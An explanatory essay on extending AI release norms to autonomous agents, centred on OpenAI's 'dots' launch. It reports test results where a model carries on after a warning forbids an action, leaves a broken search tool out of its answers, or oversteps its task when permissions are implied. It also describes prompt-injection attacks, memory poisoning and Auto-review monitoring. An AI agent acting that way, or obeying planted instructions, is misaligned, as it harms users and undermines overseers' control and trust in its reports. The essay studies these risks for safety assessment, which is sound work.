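# Applying AI Model Release Norms to Autonomous Agents

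## How release norms for AI models arose, and what an agent is made of

Release norms for artificial intelligence (AI) are the customs and written guidelines developers use to decide whether, when and how to let people outside their organisation use or obtain an AI model. Researchers and companies developed them from 2019 onwards, mostly without a legal requirement to do so. The norms cover choices such as whether to publish a model for anyone to download, keep it on the company's servers and sell access, or withhold it.

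A model gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer, as in older software. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the model does its task well. A language model's basic task is to continue a text, which includes answering questions and writing code. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, duplicate it and train it further. A developer who does not want to hand over the weights can instead offer an application programming interface (API), through which a customer's software sends requests to a model on the developer's servers and gets the replies.

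By 2026 many companies also sell agents, AI systems that use tools to pursue a goal over many steps, with little direction at each one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for release criteria for agents based on how autonomous the system is, how sensitive its field of work is and how much it can do. The criteria would cover updates and retraction as well as the first launch. The case for new criteria depends on the assumptions behind the old ones, which were first developed for a text generator.

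### GPT-2 in four sizes

GPT-2 was a language model from the AI company OpenAI. It had 1.5 billion parameters, was trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of Internet text, and could write several coherent paragraphs from a short opening. OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. The company withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code, and released a much smaller version with a technical paper. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could rebuild the model unaided, but hoped that withholding it would keep that group small at first and give the field time to discuss the matter.

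This broke with custom. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, reported the next day that academic language researchers had reacted largely negatively. Some thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI wanted publicity.

OpenAI introduced the phrase "staged release" in May, in what MIT Technology Review described as a revision of the February stance. OpenAI defined it as "the gradual release of a family of models over time", with a pause after each step to assess the effects. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives the full sequence: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. Larger models wrote coherent text more reliably, so size served as a rough measure of danger, and OpenAI could use findings from a smaller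 model when deciding whether to release the next larger one.

Four universities and institutes studied GPT-2 during the pauses between releases, some under a legal agreement that gave them the larger versions early. Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's texts. The scores, which OpenAI published in November, were 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million one and 6.91 for the largest. The small difference between the last two made OpenAI more willing to release the largest version. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune the model (train it further on a narrow set of texts) to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the largest version's output, which the company judged too low to rely on alone. Its staff also monitored online forums, where they found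 discussion of misuse but no sign that anyone was writing code for it.

Other groups' progress also influenced the decision. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and students at Brown University published a similar model before the last stage of the release. By November other developers had released larger models. OpenAI completed the staged release anyway, partly to give the field one complete example.

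It is hard to tell how much the nine months of staged release achieved. The lack of strong evidence of misuse could mean that staging worked or that the model was never very dangerous. Solaiman and colleagues expected the delay to affect mainly people of low and middling skill, and they admitted that they could not see what states or organised criminals were doing. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the aim as buying time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. That seems about right, since staging could postpone the larger models but OpenAI could not recall a smaller one once people had downloaded it. Later developers kept the name "staged release" but changed what the stages consist of.

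### From withholding files to controlling access

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, classed the GPT-2 release as only selective disclosure. OpenAI had chosen which files to share, and the smaller models were worse at harmless uses as well as harmful ones. Shevlane argued that withholding information, however much is withheld, cannot limit users to good uses of a piece of software. Microsoft researchers had this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot prone to offensive replies, which they published without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users who found substitute code online had the full chatbot, while those who didn't could produce no text. Structured access means letting people use a model without possessing it. Use controls determine who may use the model, for what purposes, and how much of its ability they can use. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from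 escaping those limits by altering or rebuilding the model. OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, was the early example. The company offered it through an API, sorted uses into generally safe, forbidden and case-by-case, monitored traffic, and could block an account or withdraw a capability that proved harmful.

Developers soon had many ways to release a model between secrecy and full publication. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) puts them in order and distinguishes six levels. Irene Solaiman was first author on the GPT-2 report and by then worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly published models.

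| Level | What outsiders get | What the developer can see | What the developer can take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only an announcement | All use, since only its own staff have the model | Nothing is out |
| Gradual or staged | More in each step, over a set period | Early misuse and partners' findings between steps | The next step; earlier ones only if the model stayed on its servers |
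| Hosted | A simple interface, such as a chat page | Users' inputs and the model's replies | Access |
| Cloud or API | Queries from the customer's own software, sometimes fine-tuning | Users and their activity | Access; it can also cap the rate of use |
| Downloadable | The weights, without some other components | Very little | Nothing reliably; users can disable filters |
| Fully open | Every component, including training data and code | Very little | Nothing |

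Each level down the list lets outsiders study more and leaves the developer with less control. Defenders of openness point to independent research and to the danger of concentrating power in a few firms. Staged release fits the list a little awkwardly because it describes a process of release over time, while the other levels describe a fixed degree of access. Solaiman notes that GPT-2 started as a staged release and would now count as downloadable.

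A model can also reach a more open level of release than its developer intended. Stability AI meant to host its image generator Stable Diffusion first and publish the weights later, but the weights leaked after 12 days. People with approved access also share logins or pass files to colleagues. Developers can withdraw a model most effectively when they host it themselves. Criticism led Meta to take down the public demo of its language model Galactica less than three days after launch.

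Solaiman also sorts what a release may contain into three overlapping groups. The first is the model itself, meaning the weights and the ability to query, adapt or examine it. The second is material for analysing risk, such as training data, test results and records of data collection. The third is material for replication, meaning the technical paper, the training code and its settings. A developer can treat each group differently, for instance by charging for queries, publishing test results and keeping the training code secret.

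Later work has extended this scheme. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguish what is available from what people can use. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, was free to download, but running it locally took at least $200,000 worth of processors. In *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024) divide a model into datasets, code and weights. They insist that a model is not yet a system, and that safety depends heavily on where and how somebody deploys it, which matters a good deal for agents.

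### What these norms take for granted

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) describes the gradient, structured access and staged release as decisions about which artefact to publish and through which interface. This framing seems to rest on four assumptions, which are sensible and mostly hold for a model that answers with text.

Release norms assume that a released model stays fixed. Researchers studying the 355-million-parameter GPT-2 over the summer could rely on the file being the same in August as in May. Testing before release makes sense because the tested model will still exist afterwards. The norms treat a later change as a separate event. Partnership on AI, a body that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups, recommends in *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* that developers renew their review when they significantly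 update a model, for example by connecting it to live databases. Outsiders who download weights can also alter them, but this creates a new artefact, and Toh and Jain stress that the original tests then provide little information about it.

The norms also assume that harm comes from what a user does with the output. Every misuse on OpenAI's 2019 list requires a person to act, since a fake news story does no harm until someone posts it. The company's threat analysis therefore ranked people, from curious amateurs up to state-sponsored groups, and Shevlane's use controls begin with who the user is and what the user wants. Bias is a partial exception because a prejudiced answer can do harm without any ill intent, but that harm still depends on someone reading the answer and acting on it.

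Another assumption behind these norms is that a model's effects begin at release. OpenAI proposed to evaluate impacts after each stage, which presupposes that impacts start when a stage is released. Solaiman places the fully closed level at the low-risk end of her gradient for the same reason. She worries that it concentrates power and lacks outside scrutiny, but she does not suggest that a model might be acting on outsiders while it remains closed.

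Finally, developers control a model through its interface, using accounts, filters, rate limits and bans. Toh and Jain write that a host can use this access to monitor use, slow it down, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. A developer who publishes the weights gives up these controls over every copy, and Partnership on AI warns that the original developer will in effect be unable to shut down what others build from them. The long argument over open and closed models is largely about whether developers should keep this control.

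One test for a "frontier" model in Partnership on AI's guidance is whether the provider lets the model execute commands or act directly in the real world. This treats acting as a sign of an especially advanced model, but a model's ability to act depends at least as much on what the developer has connected it to. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for governing agents in large companies, argues that certifying an agent does not certify its behaviour, as it would with conventional automation.

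### An agent, part by part

A user might ask an agent that manages their business travel to get them to the Lisbon conference in March, stay within the company's limits, and deal with the receipts afterwards. A chatbot would reply with advice, but an agent works in a loop. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes this loop as planning, acting, observing the result, adjusting, and repeating until the task is done or a person has to step in. In Anthropic's example, its Claude model reads each photo of a receipt, works out the amount and category, and submits the claim. If the company's system flags a hotel bill as over the nightly cap, Claude may stop and ask whether to fetch the expense policy before trying again.

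The model is the part of an agent that the release norms were written for. It takes in the request and everything gathered so far and produces the next step as text, such as an instruction to search for flights on 9 March. Its weights do not change while it does this, and the same weights may serve many users at once. The assumption of a fixed artefact therefore holds for the weights, but it may not hold for the choice of model. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* points out that some agent products let the user plug in a different one.

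The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and limits, and so makes it an agent. It turns the line about 9 March into a query to a flight-search service, feeds the results back to the model, and decides when to stop. Developers use the word differently. Anthropic reserves it for the instructions and guardrails, such as a rule to flag any expense over a hundred dollars, while Hugging Face reserves it for the layer that runs the loop and calls the instructions "scaffolding". United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) defines it more broadly, as everything through which a model receives context, uses tools, keeps its state and produces effects outside itself. The paper concludes from evidence on existing agents that a modest model in a good harness can be more dependable than a strong model in a poor one, and that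 testing the model alone is insufficient. Because a developer can change what an agent does by rewriting the harness, without touching the weights, it is unclear whether an agent can be treated as a fixed artefact.

Tools are the services the agent can use: flight search, a hotel's booking page, email, the calendar, and the expense system. They turn the model's output into a reservation or a sent message without anyone reading it first. This weakens the assumption that harm comes from what a user does with the output.

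Tools also expose an agent to text written by strangers. Suppose the hotel's page contains a hidden line telling any AI system that reads it to forward the user's last ten emails to some address. This is prompt injection, an attempt to redirect an agent by hiding instructions in content it reads. An attacker can do this without having an account with the developer or ever using the product. Anthropic trains its models to recognise such attacks, monitors traffic for them and hires outside testers, but says that these defences together don't guarantee protection.

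Memory is what the agent keeps from one session to the next. Our travel agent might store the user's passport expiry date, a dislike of early flights and a bad experience with one airline. Since April 2025, OpenAI has run a background process in ChatGPT, which it calls dreaming, that compiles memories from past conversations without the user asking. Two people's travel agents that were identical when purchased will book differently after six months. A false or planted memory can also steer later bookings, a risk that United Nations University calls memory poisoning. Memory is therefore another reason an agent is not a fixed artefact, since it can change the agent's behaviour without an update from the developer.

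Credentials are the passwords, access tokens and payment details the agent uses to get into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's 2026 release notes describe a wallet for its "dots", agents in ChatGPT that can shop for a user. The agent pays with a substitute card credential and never sees the real card number. Before each payment, the user reviews the merchant, items and total, then authorises the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. According to the notes, approval does not by itself confirm an order, and the user should check with the merchant.

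An agent with credentials can have effects outside the developer's interface. Once an airline has issued a ticket, for example, closing the user's account with the developer does not cancel it. These effects can also occur before release. If the developer's staff test an unreleased travel agent with a working payment card, it can make a real hotel booking before any customer has the product.

Permissions set what the agent may read, change, spend or send. In Anthropic's apps, a user can mark each kind of action as always allowed, needing approval or blocked, so that the agent may read the calendar freely but must ask before it sends an invitation. This pause for approval is called a confirmation. Anthropic acknowledges that people stop paying attention when a task brings dozens of confirmations, and its coding agent can instead show the whole plan for approval at the start. Permissions put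 in doubt the assumption that the developer has control, because the developer builds the settings but the traveller, or the traveller's employer, chooses them.

The last part is the schedule, a list of things the agent will do later or whenever some condition is met. According to OpenAI's release notes for July 2026, its agent ChatGPT Work can run tasks once, repeat them at intervals or on a trigger, or monitor something for changes. The travel agent might check the Lisbon flight every hour and rebook if the airline cancels. If it rebooks at three in the morning, no user is present to act on its output, and the rebooking may come weeks after anyone last typed a request.

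Toh and Jain propose a scale of autonomy from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources or modify its own deployment. A travel-booking agent that stops for approval at each booking would be at level 2. With standing permission to rebook overnight, it would move to level 3, where their scheme starts to push a system towards the most restricted class of access. The user has changed two settings, but the model and harness are the same.

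## What is released: a model, an agent product or a running agent

The traveller who gave a booking agent standing permission to rebook overnight made the system more autonomous, although its developer had released nothing new. Whether release norms should cover that change depends on what the developer released. It may have released a model, or an agent product, which combines a model with a harness, tools and default permissions and is offered to customers under one name. Or the relevant unit may be the running agent, which works for one user or organisation and has its own memory, credentials and unfinished tasks.

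| Unit | What it consists of | How many there are | Who or what can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Weights | One per version | The developer, by further training |
| Agent product | A model, a harness, tools and default permissions | One per product, in a form that changes often | The developer, usually without any training |
| Running agent | The product plus one customer's memory, files, credentials, permissions and schedule | At least one per customer | The user, the user's employer, the agent's own work, and strangers whose text it reads |

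Release norms developed around models. Someone who still treats the model as the unit of release could argue that the model determines the risk, so a new agent built on a model the developer has already assessed needs no new assessment.

Few people would defend this argument explicitly, but a company that launches an agent with only its model's safety report acts as if it were sound. The argument has some merit, since testing is slow and expensive, one model can underlie hundreds of products, and most of what makes an agent good at breaking into computers comes from the model's weights. It is also valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to say which premise is false. OpenAI's launch in September 2026 is an unusually good test because the company built a new kind of agent on a model it had already released, then published results for the combination.

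### OpenAI's dots

A dot is a personal agent that keeps working when its user is away. OpenAI launched dots on 29 September 2026 and describes them in *Introducing dots* as "always-on agents built to handle everything". Each dot has its own computer and browser in the cloud. It can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026), and users can inspect its computer or give it access to their own laptop. One early tester's dot noticed an invoice he had forgotten to send, prepared it, and sent it once he approved. A dot often hands parts of a job to subagents, which are other agents it starts and directs. The dot also keeps a record of its user's preferences, past conversations and decisions, and contacts the user only when something needs review, according to Forlini's *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse* (2026).

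The product came with several limits. Dots ask before taking sensitive actions, such as permanently deleting data or installing software, and they need approval for purchases. When a dot does background research that nobody requested, its tools are read-only, so it cannot send messages or change anything in a connected app. Users can also write their own rules about what a dot may do alone. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes a separate check on actions before the dot carries them out.

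At launch, OpenAI gradually released dots to subscribers aged 18 and over on two of its more expensive plans, Pro and Business Premium, in supported markets. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) excluded Pro users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK; Forlini guessed that strict privacy law was the reason. Large organisations on the Enterprise plan got a beta version that stayed off until an administrator switched it on. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, that dots need a lot of computing power and that a limited launch would help the company and its users learn how people use them. Keverenge (2026) mentions a November trial with selected subscribers in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*. OpenAI then opened dots to the cheaper Plus plan on 2 December. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people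 in ChatGPT* announced access in the excluded European countries on the same day, and dots were switched on by default for Enterprise.

OpenAI built dots on GPT-6 Astra, which had been on the market since 3 September. (It had a newer version, GPT-6.1 Astra, but withheld it the day before dots launched because of concerns about its behaviour.) A system card is a developer's report on the safety tests and safeguards for a model or product. OpenAI documented dots in an appendix to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), 26 days after the card itself came out, and so presented dots as an addition to a model. The contents of the appendix fit that description less well.

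### Had OpenAI assessed the model?

The main card covers harmful requests, attempts to trick the model into answering them, prompt injection, dangerous capabilities and misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that go against what the user or developer intends. For example, Astra withstood 99.79% of prompt injection attacks, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

It is less clear what an assessment of "the model" measures. A model cannot delete files without a harness, so a tester has to put it in one to find out whether it deletes files it shouldn't. For part of the card, that harness was Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software. In one simulation, OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 Codex tasks from inside the company, and Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. This result is encouraging for Astra in Codex on the sort of work OpenAI's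 staff give it. Other tests leave out the safeguards that a real product would add, so their published numbers may well understate how safe the product is. On 9 September, OpenAI added a caution to the card that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

In one place OpenAI did base its assessment of the agent on its assessment of the model. Its Preparedness Framework, which rates dangerous capabilities, has a level called High and a top level called Critical. OpenAI treats the model, Astra, as High in biology and chemistry and Critical in cybersecurity. It repeated both ratings for the agent, dots, and referred readers to the tests of Astra.

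Repeating the rating looks fine in cybersecurity, since there is no higher level for dots to reach. In biology, however, Astra was below the Critical thresholds, scoring 0.528 on one test where the threshold was 0.600. A model's score on hard problems can depend on how much work it is allowed to do. In a test of writing working attacks on software, the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.3%, ahead of the newer GPT-6 Sol's best of 22.1%, by producing far more text. An always-on agent with subagents can do a great deal of work, and the repeated rating assumes that this would not raise Astra to a Critical threshold in biology. That may well be true, but it depends on the harness, so we can't confirm it from the weights alone.

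### Four minutes to a year

If the model determines the risk, changing how long it works should make little difference to its behavior. Dots have a new time budget setting that guides how long they work on a task. To test its effect, OpenAI reran several tests from the main card in simulation, giving Astra a deadline, a clock it could check and a way to wait. The budgets went up to a year of simulated time.

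One test measured how often Astra continued an action after a warning prohibited it. In another, the search tool did not work, and testers counted how often the model's final answer didn't mention this. The last row shows the same model with no time budget, at its maximum reasoning setting.

| Simulated time budget | Carried on despite a warning | Failed to mention the broken search tool |
|---|---|---|
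| 4 minutes | 17.2% | 3.0% |
| 30 minutes | 15.4% | 3.3% |
| 4 hours | 15.4% | 3.3% |
| 1 year | 15.0% | 2.5% |
| None, maximum reasoning | 17.4% | 1.6% |

These numbers support the first premise, since none of them rises as the budget grows. At all four budgets, Astra also never completed an action that had been blocked by Auto-review, a second model that checks certain commands before they run. It never pursued a decoy that OpenAI had planted in some difficult hacking exercises either. The one apparent attempt, at the four-hour budget, turned out on inspection to be a false alarm.

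The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. OpenAI points out that a one-year budget is far from anything in the model's training and that Astra used less of its simulated time there, so the lower rate may only mean that it tried less hard. Also, during a simulated year the clock moves, but no mail arrives, the user does not change jobs, and the agent's memory does not fill up with twelve months of someone's affairs. The tests show that telling Astra it has a long time does not make it behave worse, but they do not show how it would behave after actually running for a long time.

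Ignoring a warning in 15% of runs is not a small rate, even though OpenAI notes that the stakes in this test are mostly low and that a real product has controls that would plausibly stop many of the attempts. Even if the model determines a dot's risk, it doesn't follow that the risk is acceptable in an agent that runs all day with access to its user's email.

### The same model in two harnesses

OpenAI tested the premise more directly by keeping the weights constant and changing the harness. It used simulated workplaces and chose the harder cases, where misbehaviour was more likely. Astra showed severe misaligned behaviour in 0.84% of cases in the dots harness, slightly less than in the Codex harness. OpenAI also compared how well its misuse filters worked in each harness. They blocked 92% of attempts to develop exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw) in both. For high-risk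 cyber activity, they blocked 87.5% in dots and 85% in the comparison setup.

The two harnesses produced matching results, but OpenAI had also written a new confirmation policy for dots, the instructions on when an agent must stop and ask. It did so because dots are more persistent and start more things by themselves. The dots harness also gives those instructions higher priority than Codex does. The match is therefore evidence that OpenAI noticed the difference in behavior and compensated for it, not that the harness has little effect. To separate the effect of the harness from that of the policy, OpenAI would have to run dots under Codex's policy, which might well produce a worse result.

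Another experiment shows how much the harness can change behaviour. Testers gave the model a browsing task without Internet access and left a message board for it to find. The board contained messages, apparently from other AI agents, with improper instructions, such as to disclose private information or approve illicit access. When OpenAI first ran this test, without the dots harness, Astra tried to communicate with the supposed agents in 27% of the runs in which it found the board, though it never carried out an unauthorised action. With the dots harness, it did not engage with the board in any run.

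The most likely reason is the confirmation policy, which restricts contact with outside agents unless the user has explicitly asked for it. With the same weights, written instructions and the software that enforces them seem to have reduced the behaviour from about a quarter of runs to none. This is good for the safety of dots, but it is evidence against the premise that the model determines the risk, since careless instructions can presumably bring the behaviour back.

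### Attacks by email

Dots read a lot of text written by strangers, so OpenAI paid particular attention to prompt injection. In the bulk version of its main test, a dot received 500 simulated emails, 166 of which were attacks meant to make it reveal private information, forward mail or divert a payment. An automated attacker called GPT-Red wrote the attacks, using realistic sender identities. OpenAI gave GPT-Red the dot's confirmation policy and descriptions of its tools, which is more than a real criminal would usually have. None of the 16,600 attacks over 100 runs succeeded. In another version, GPT-Red kept rewriting a single email based on the dot's responses. It made 2,638 valid attempts in 100 chains, and all of them failed.

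This is impressive, but OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, so the attacks may be the kind Astra is best prepared for. Also, in the rewriting test, each new email went to a dot with no record of the earlier ones, so the test provides little evidence of how a dot would handle an attacker who spends weeks gaining its trust.

Human testers did somewhat better than the machine. OpenAI had people from inside and outside the company attack dots in realistic workplaces, often by impersonating a colleague or posing as a marketplace website. Hidden instructions and malicious attachments generally failed, and every attempt to add outsiders to internal meetings failed. But the testers found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and when they asked for confirmation. OpenAI rewrote the confirmation policy and retested selected scenarios, including some where the user had told the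 dot never to ask permission. It reported that the changes had fixed the problems in those scenarios. Although some known vulnerabilities remained, OpenAI judged the launch appropriate because the attacks typically needed a lot of preparation, worked only with very permissive users or advanced techniques, and were often hard to reproduce.

This episode is stronger evidence against the argument than any of the percentages. The testers found a fault in the product, and OpenAI fixed it in the product by changing a policy. Someone reading the model's card on 3 September could not have known about the fault, because the agent that had it was not yet on sale.

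### Changed permissions and long chains of tasks

OpenAI also wrote some new tests of how dots respond when circumstances change while they are working. In one test, each episode contained a single task, and partway through it the circumstances changed. For example, the user might withdraw a permission or narrow what the dot could do. The dot was supposed to adapt, which could mean stopping. Dots passed 45 of 49 episodes (91.8%), including all 17 in which a permission explicitly changed. OpenAI found some ambiguity about the intended limits in the four failed episodes.

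That is encouraging, although 17 cases is a small sample. An agent that got one such case in ten wrong would still pass all 17 about one time in six.

In the other test, the most informative in the appendix, a dot got an initial task, then five or ten related tasks, then a final one, all in the same persistent environment. Its authorisation often changed between tasks without the user saying so, and it had to work out the limits from business records, earlier decisions, context and common sense, as a new employee would. OpenAI saw no severe violations, but it did see moderate ones, where a dot went beyond its task with limited consequences, for example by carrying information from one job into an unrelated one or editing a shared document. The rate of moderate violations was 8.6% with five tasks in between and 19.7% with ten.

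Some increase is expected, because more tasks mean more chances to make a mistake. If every task carried the same small risk, increasing the total from seven tasks to twelve would raise the rate from 8.6% to about 14%. The observed rate is higher, so the later tasks may be riskier than the earlier ones, perhaps because the dot has more old permissions and information to confuse with the new. Giving the model more room to reason improved the results for the longer chain, so this is at least a partial remedy.

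Here the weights, harness and confirmation policy were all the same, and the only difference was that the dot had done five more jobs. A defender of the first premise could reply that the weakness belongs to the model and that a longer test of the model would have found it. OpenAI does say that similar situations arise in ordinary Codex sessions with many instructions. That reply is reasonable, but the developer then has to decide how long a history to test. The answer depends on the product, because a busy dot might reach a twelfth task in the same environment in a morning, while a chatbot that forgets each conversation may never reach one.

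OpenAI also gave dots misleading notifications that encouraged them to jump to conclusions or act improperly, and recorded no misaligned behaviour in 151 tasks. It separately tested the version of Auto-review that checks a dot's actions, using records of work by its employees' dots that it had edited so that an action became forbidden. There were 30 cases in each of six categories, such as destructive actions and spending without approval. The reviewer did well in general, but slightly less well when it was unclear whether the user had authorised the action. The chained tasks, the four failed episodes and the reviewer's weakest category all involve permission that was implied but never stated. Dots seem to be good at obeying explicit limits and worse at inferring unspoken ones, which are most of the limits a personal assistant has to follow.

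The first premise is therefore false as it stands. The model determines much of the risk. It limits what an agent can do, and Astra's resistance to bad instructions and indifference to deadlines showed up in dots too. But the harness and the agent's history also make a measurable difference. A weaker conclusion still holds: a new agent on an assessed model needs a smaller assessment than a new model would, focused on what the agent adds. OpenAI did roughly this for the dots launch. It carried over the capability ratings, reran some tests, wrote new ones, and had its internal Safety Advisory Group make a separate recommendation on the safeguards.

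### No two dots are the same for long

If a dot's behaviour depends on what it has already done, the real unit of release may be the running agent. By November, a dot managing a landlord's repairs and a dot looking for sales leads shared the same weights and harness but little else.

The differences go beyond what most people would call memory. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own machines, and Latent Space's *Unpacking ChatGPT Work* attributes much of its appeal to having a computer to itself. It could create folders, install software and maintain databases, and reuse them in later conversations. A dot also has its own computer. Anyone checking a particular dot's state would have to look at its files as well as its chat history, and might find a script that it wrote in October and still runs every morning.

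Still, "release" is an awkward word for a running agent. Its user creates it and it begins to change at once, so nobody can test a finished version beforehand. OpenAI could not assess each dot before it started work, and most users would not let the company read through their affairs to try. A developer can instead test how the product behaves after different kinds of history, as OpenAI did with chains of seven and twelve tasks, and report how far the tests went. Someone whose dot has been working for six months would then at least know that it is beyond the tested range.

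The agent product is probably the best of the three units for a launch decision. It is specific enough to test, since it comes with a definite harness, tools and policy, and there are few enough products to test each one. The running agent is a better unit for decisions after launch, such as whose agent to monitor or stop. But products also change after launch. A month after launch, OpenAI began letting some American users text their dots, with the same memory and connections as in the app. By December, dots could sign in to websites through a password manager, and OpenAI was planning to give them their own email addresses. Anyone could write to those addresses, which would give attackers another way in, so a developer that assesses releases by product will want to repeat the email tests with them.

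### What developers of agents document

OpenAI's appendix is well above the usual standard. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) surveyed 30 widely used agent products as of 31 December 2025. It excluded tools for a single profession and products not yet on general sale, and sorted the 30 into chat applications with tools, agents that operate a web browser, and platforms on which businesses build agents. The survey searched public sources for 45 pieces of information about each product, eight of which concerned safety, evaluation and social impact. It found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries in those eight areas.

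| Type of agent | Products | Safety entries with no public information |
|---|---|---|
| Chat applications with tools | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Browser agents | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Business platforms | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was the only product with information in all eight fields. The developers Manus and Moonshot AI each had information in one. The developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclosed no results from their own safety tests, and the researchers found no information on testing by outsiders for 23 of the agents.

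When developers document anything, they mostly document the model rather than the product. The makers of seven of the 30 agents published system cards covering issues such as catastrophic risk and misuse. Only four agents had a card of their own: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (A case study in the same paper counts only two.) Developers of nine agents published capability scores for the agent, so several had evidently tested the whole product but reported only the flattering results.

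For these figures, Staufer and colleagues counted only information about the agent itself, so even a thorough safety report on the underlying model did not fill any gaps. Someone who accepts the argument from model to agent would say that many of the documents the Index counts as missing are unnecessary. An empty entry also means that the researchers found nothing public in English or Mandarin, and the company may have run tests without publishing them. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries; 23% replied in some form, and four of the 30 offered substantive comments.

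Almost all the agents in the Index run on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so evaluators who understand a handful of models have covered part of the risk in nearly every product. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge this reason for concentrating on models, but warn that regulators and buyers may get "false assurance from model-only documentation", because the behaviour that matters for safety comes from planning, tools, memory and policies as well as from the model.

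Perplexity's browser agent Comet is an example of what they have in mind. Once a user gives it a task, Comet works on its own, without pausing for approval of sensitive steps. The researchers found no safety evaluation of Comet as an agent and no third-party testing, although Perplexity had published research on defences against prompt injection. During 2025, security researchers found several ways to attack Comet, including putting text on a web page that it would carry out as commands. A report on whichever model Comet was using could hardly have covered that flaw, because it came from how the product mixed web page text with the user's instructions.

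On the business platforms, it can be hard to say whose product an agent is. With HubSpot's Breeze, the customer makes an agent by filling in templates and decides whether its actions need approval. Approval is required by default, but an agent triggered by a change in the data can run in the background without it. HubSpot cannot foresee every use of the agent, and the customer has no way to inspect the model. Nine of the 30 products let the customer choose between models from different companies, so the customer can replace the model whose assessment the argument relies on.

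OpenAI now rents out the harness as well. Its *Laidiena piezīmes* (2026), the Latvian version of its release notes, list a 10 September public beta of a service that supplies a managed Codex harness, to which customers attach their own tools. The company seems aware that the model is only a part. When OpenAI (2026) introduced Presence, a product for companies that want agents to handle customer and internal work, it wrote that making such agents reliable "requires more than a model".

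### Giving the whole agent a version number

If a developer decides to assess the agent product, it needs to be able to say which version it assessed. This is easy for a model, because the weights are a file and anyone can check that two copies match. It is harder for an agent, which consists of a model, prompts, tools, policies and software, each of which can change separately.

Software engineers have long used configuration management to track what makes up a system. They list its parts, give each part a version, and record a baseline, a fixed list of which versions belong together. *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (2026), by Quessadda-Vial of the consultancy PwC, proposes extending this to agents. Each model, prompt, tool, skill and workflow becomes an item with its own history. Nobody may edit a recorded version, so any change produces a new one. The scheme also records the dependencies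 between items.

Those links let a developer work out which parts a change affects. Each item has an impact level from a finite scale. When somebody changes an item, its level spreads along the links to everything that depends on it. Levels can rise in the process but never fall, and since the scale is finite, the spreading has to stop. Quessadda-Vial proves that it stops at a unique result, the smallest set of levels consistent with the links and the original change. Two people who start from the same change will therefore get the same list of affected parts. If OpenAI used such a scheme for dots, a new confirmation policy would leave the weights untouched but would mark the dots product as changed, along with the email and message-board results that depended on the old policy.

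Quessadda-Vial compared five commercial platforms that developers use to run and monitor AI applications. All five keep versions of prompts, but none offers a fixed baseline for the whole configuration as a standard feature. The paper's software can read configurations from three common frameworks for building agents, including OpenAI's, and convert them to one format. The evaluation shows that this record-keeping works on the paper's examples, but it does not establish whether it makes agents safer. How informative a baseline is depends on the tests that a developer runs on it.

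The proposal also strictly separates the configuration from any one run of it. It puts the configuration under control and records what happens in a run so that people can trace it back. A dot's memories of its user and the files on its computer would presumably belong to the run. Two dots could therefore have the same version number even if one had done seven tasks and the other twelve, a difference that more than doubled the rate of violations in OpenAI's tests.

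## Effects outside the company before any release

Release norms treat launch as the deadline for assessment, whether a developer assesses the model, the product or the running agent. The reasoning is roughly that an AI system can harm people outside the company only if some of them have access to it, and none do before release. On this view, the system cannot harm outsiders until then, so the developer's duties towards them can wait. Norms that call for testing before release fit the same reasoning, because they treat the tests as preparation that the company does on its own computers without putting anyone else at risk.

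The second premise is true almost by definition, except for leaks and thefts, which play no part in what follows. The first premise was reasonable for GPT-2, because a person had to post the fake news it wrote. But an agent with tools can affect people who have no access to it, for example by posting on their websites or logging in to their systems. The first premise is therefore false for any agent that has, or can find, a way out of the company's network. OpenAI had two such cases in the summer of 2026, one nearly harmless and one more harmful.

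### A pull request from an unreleased model

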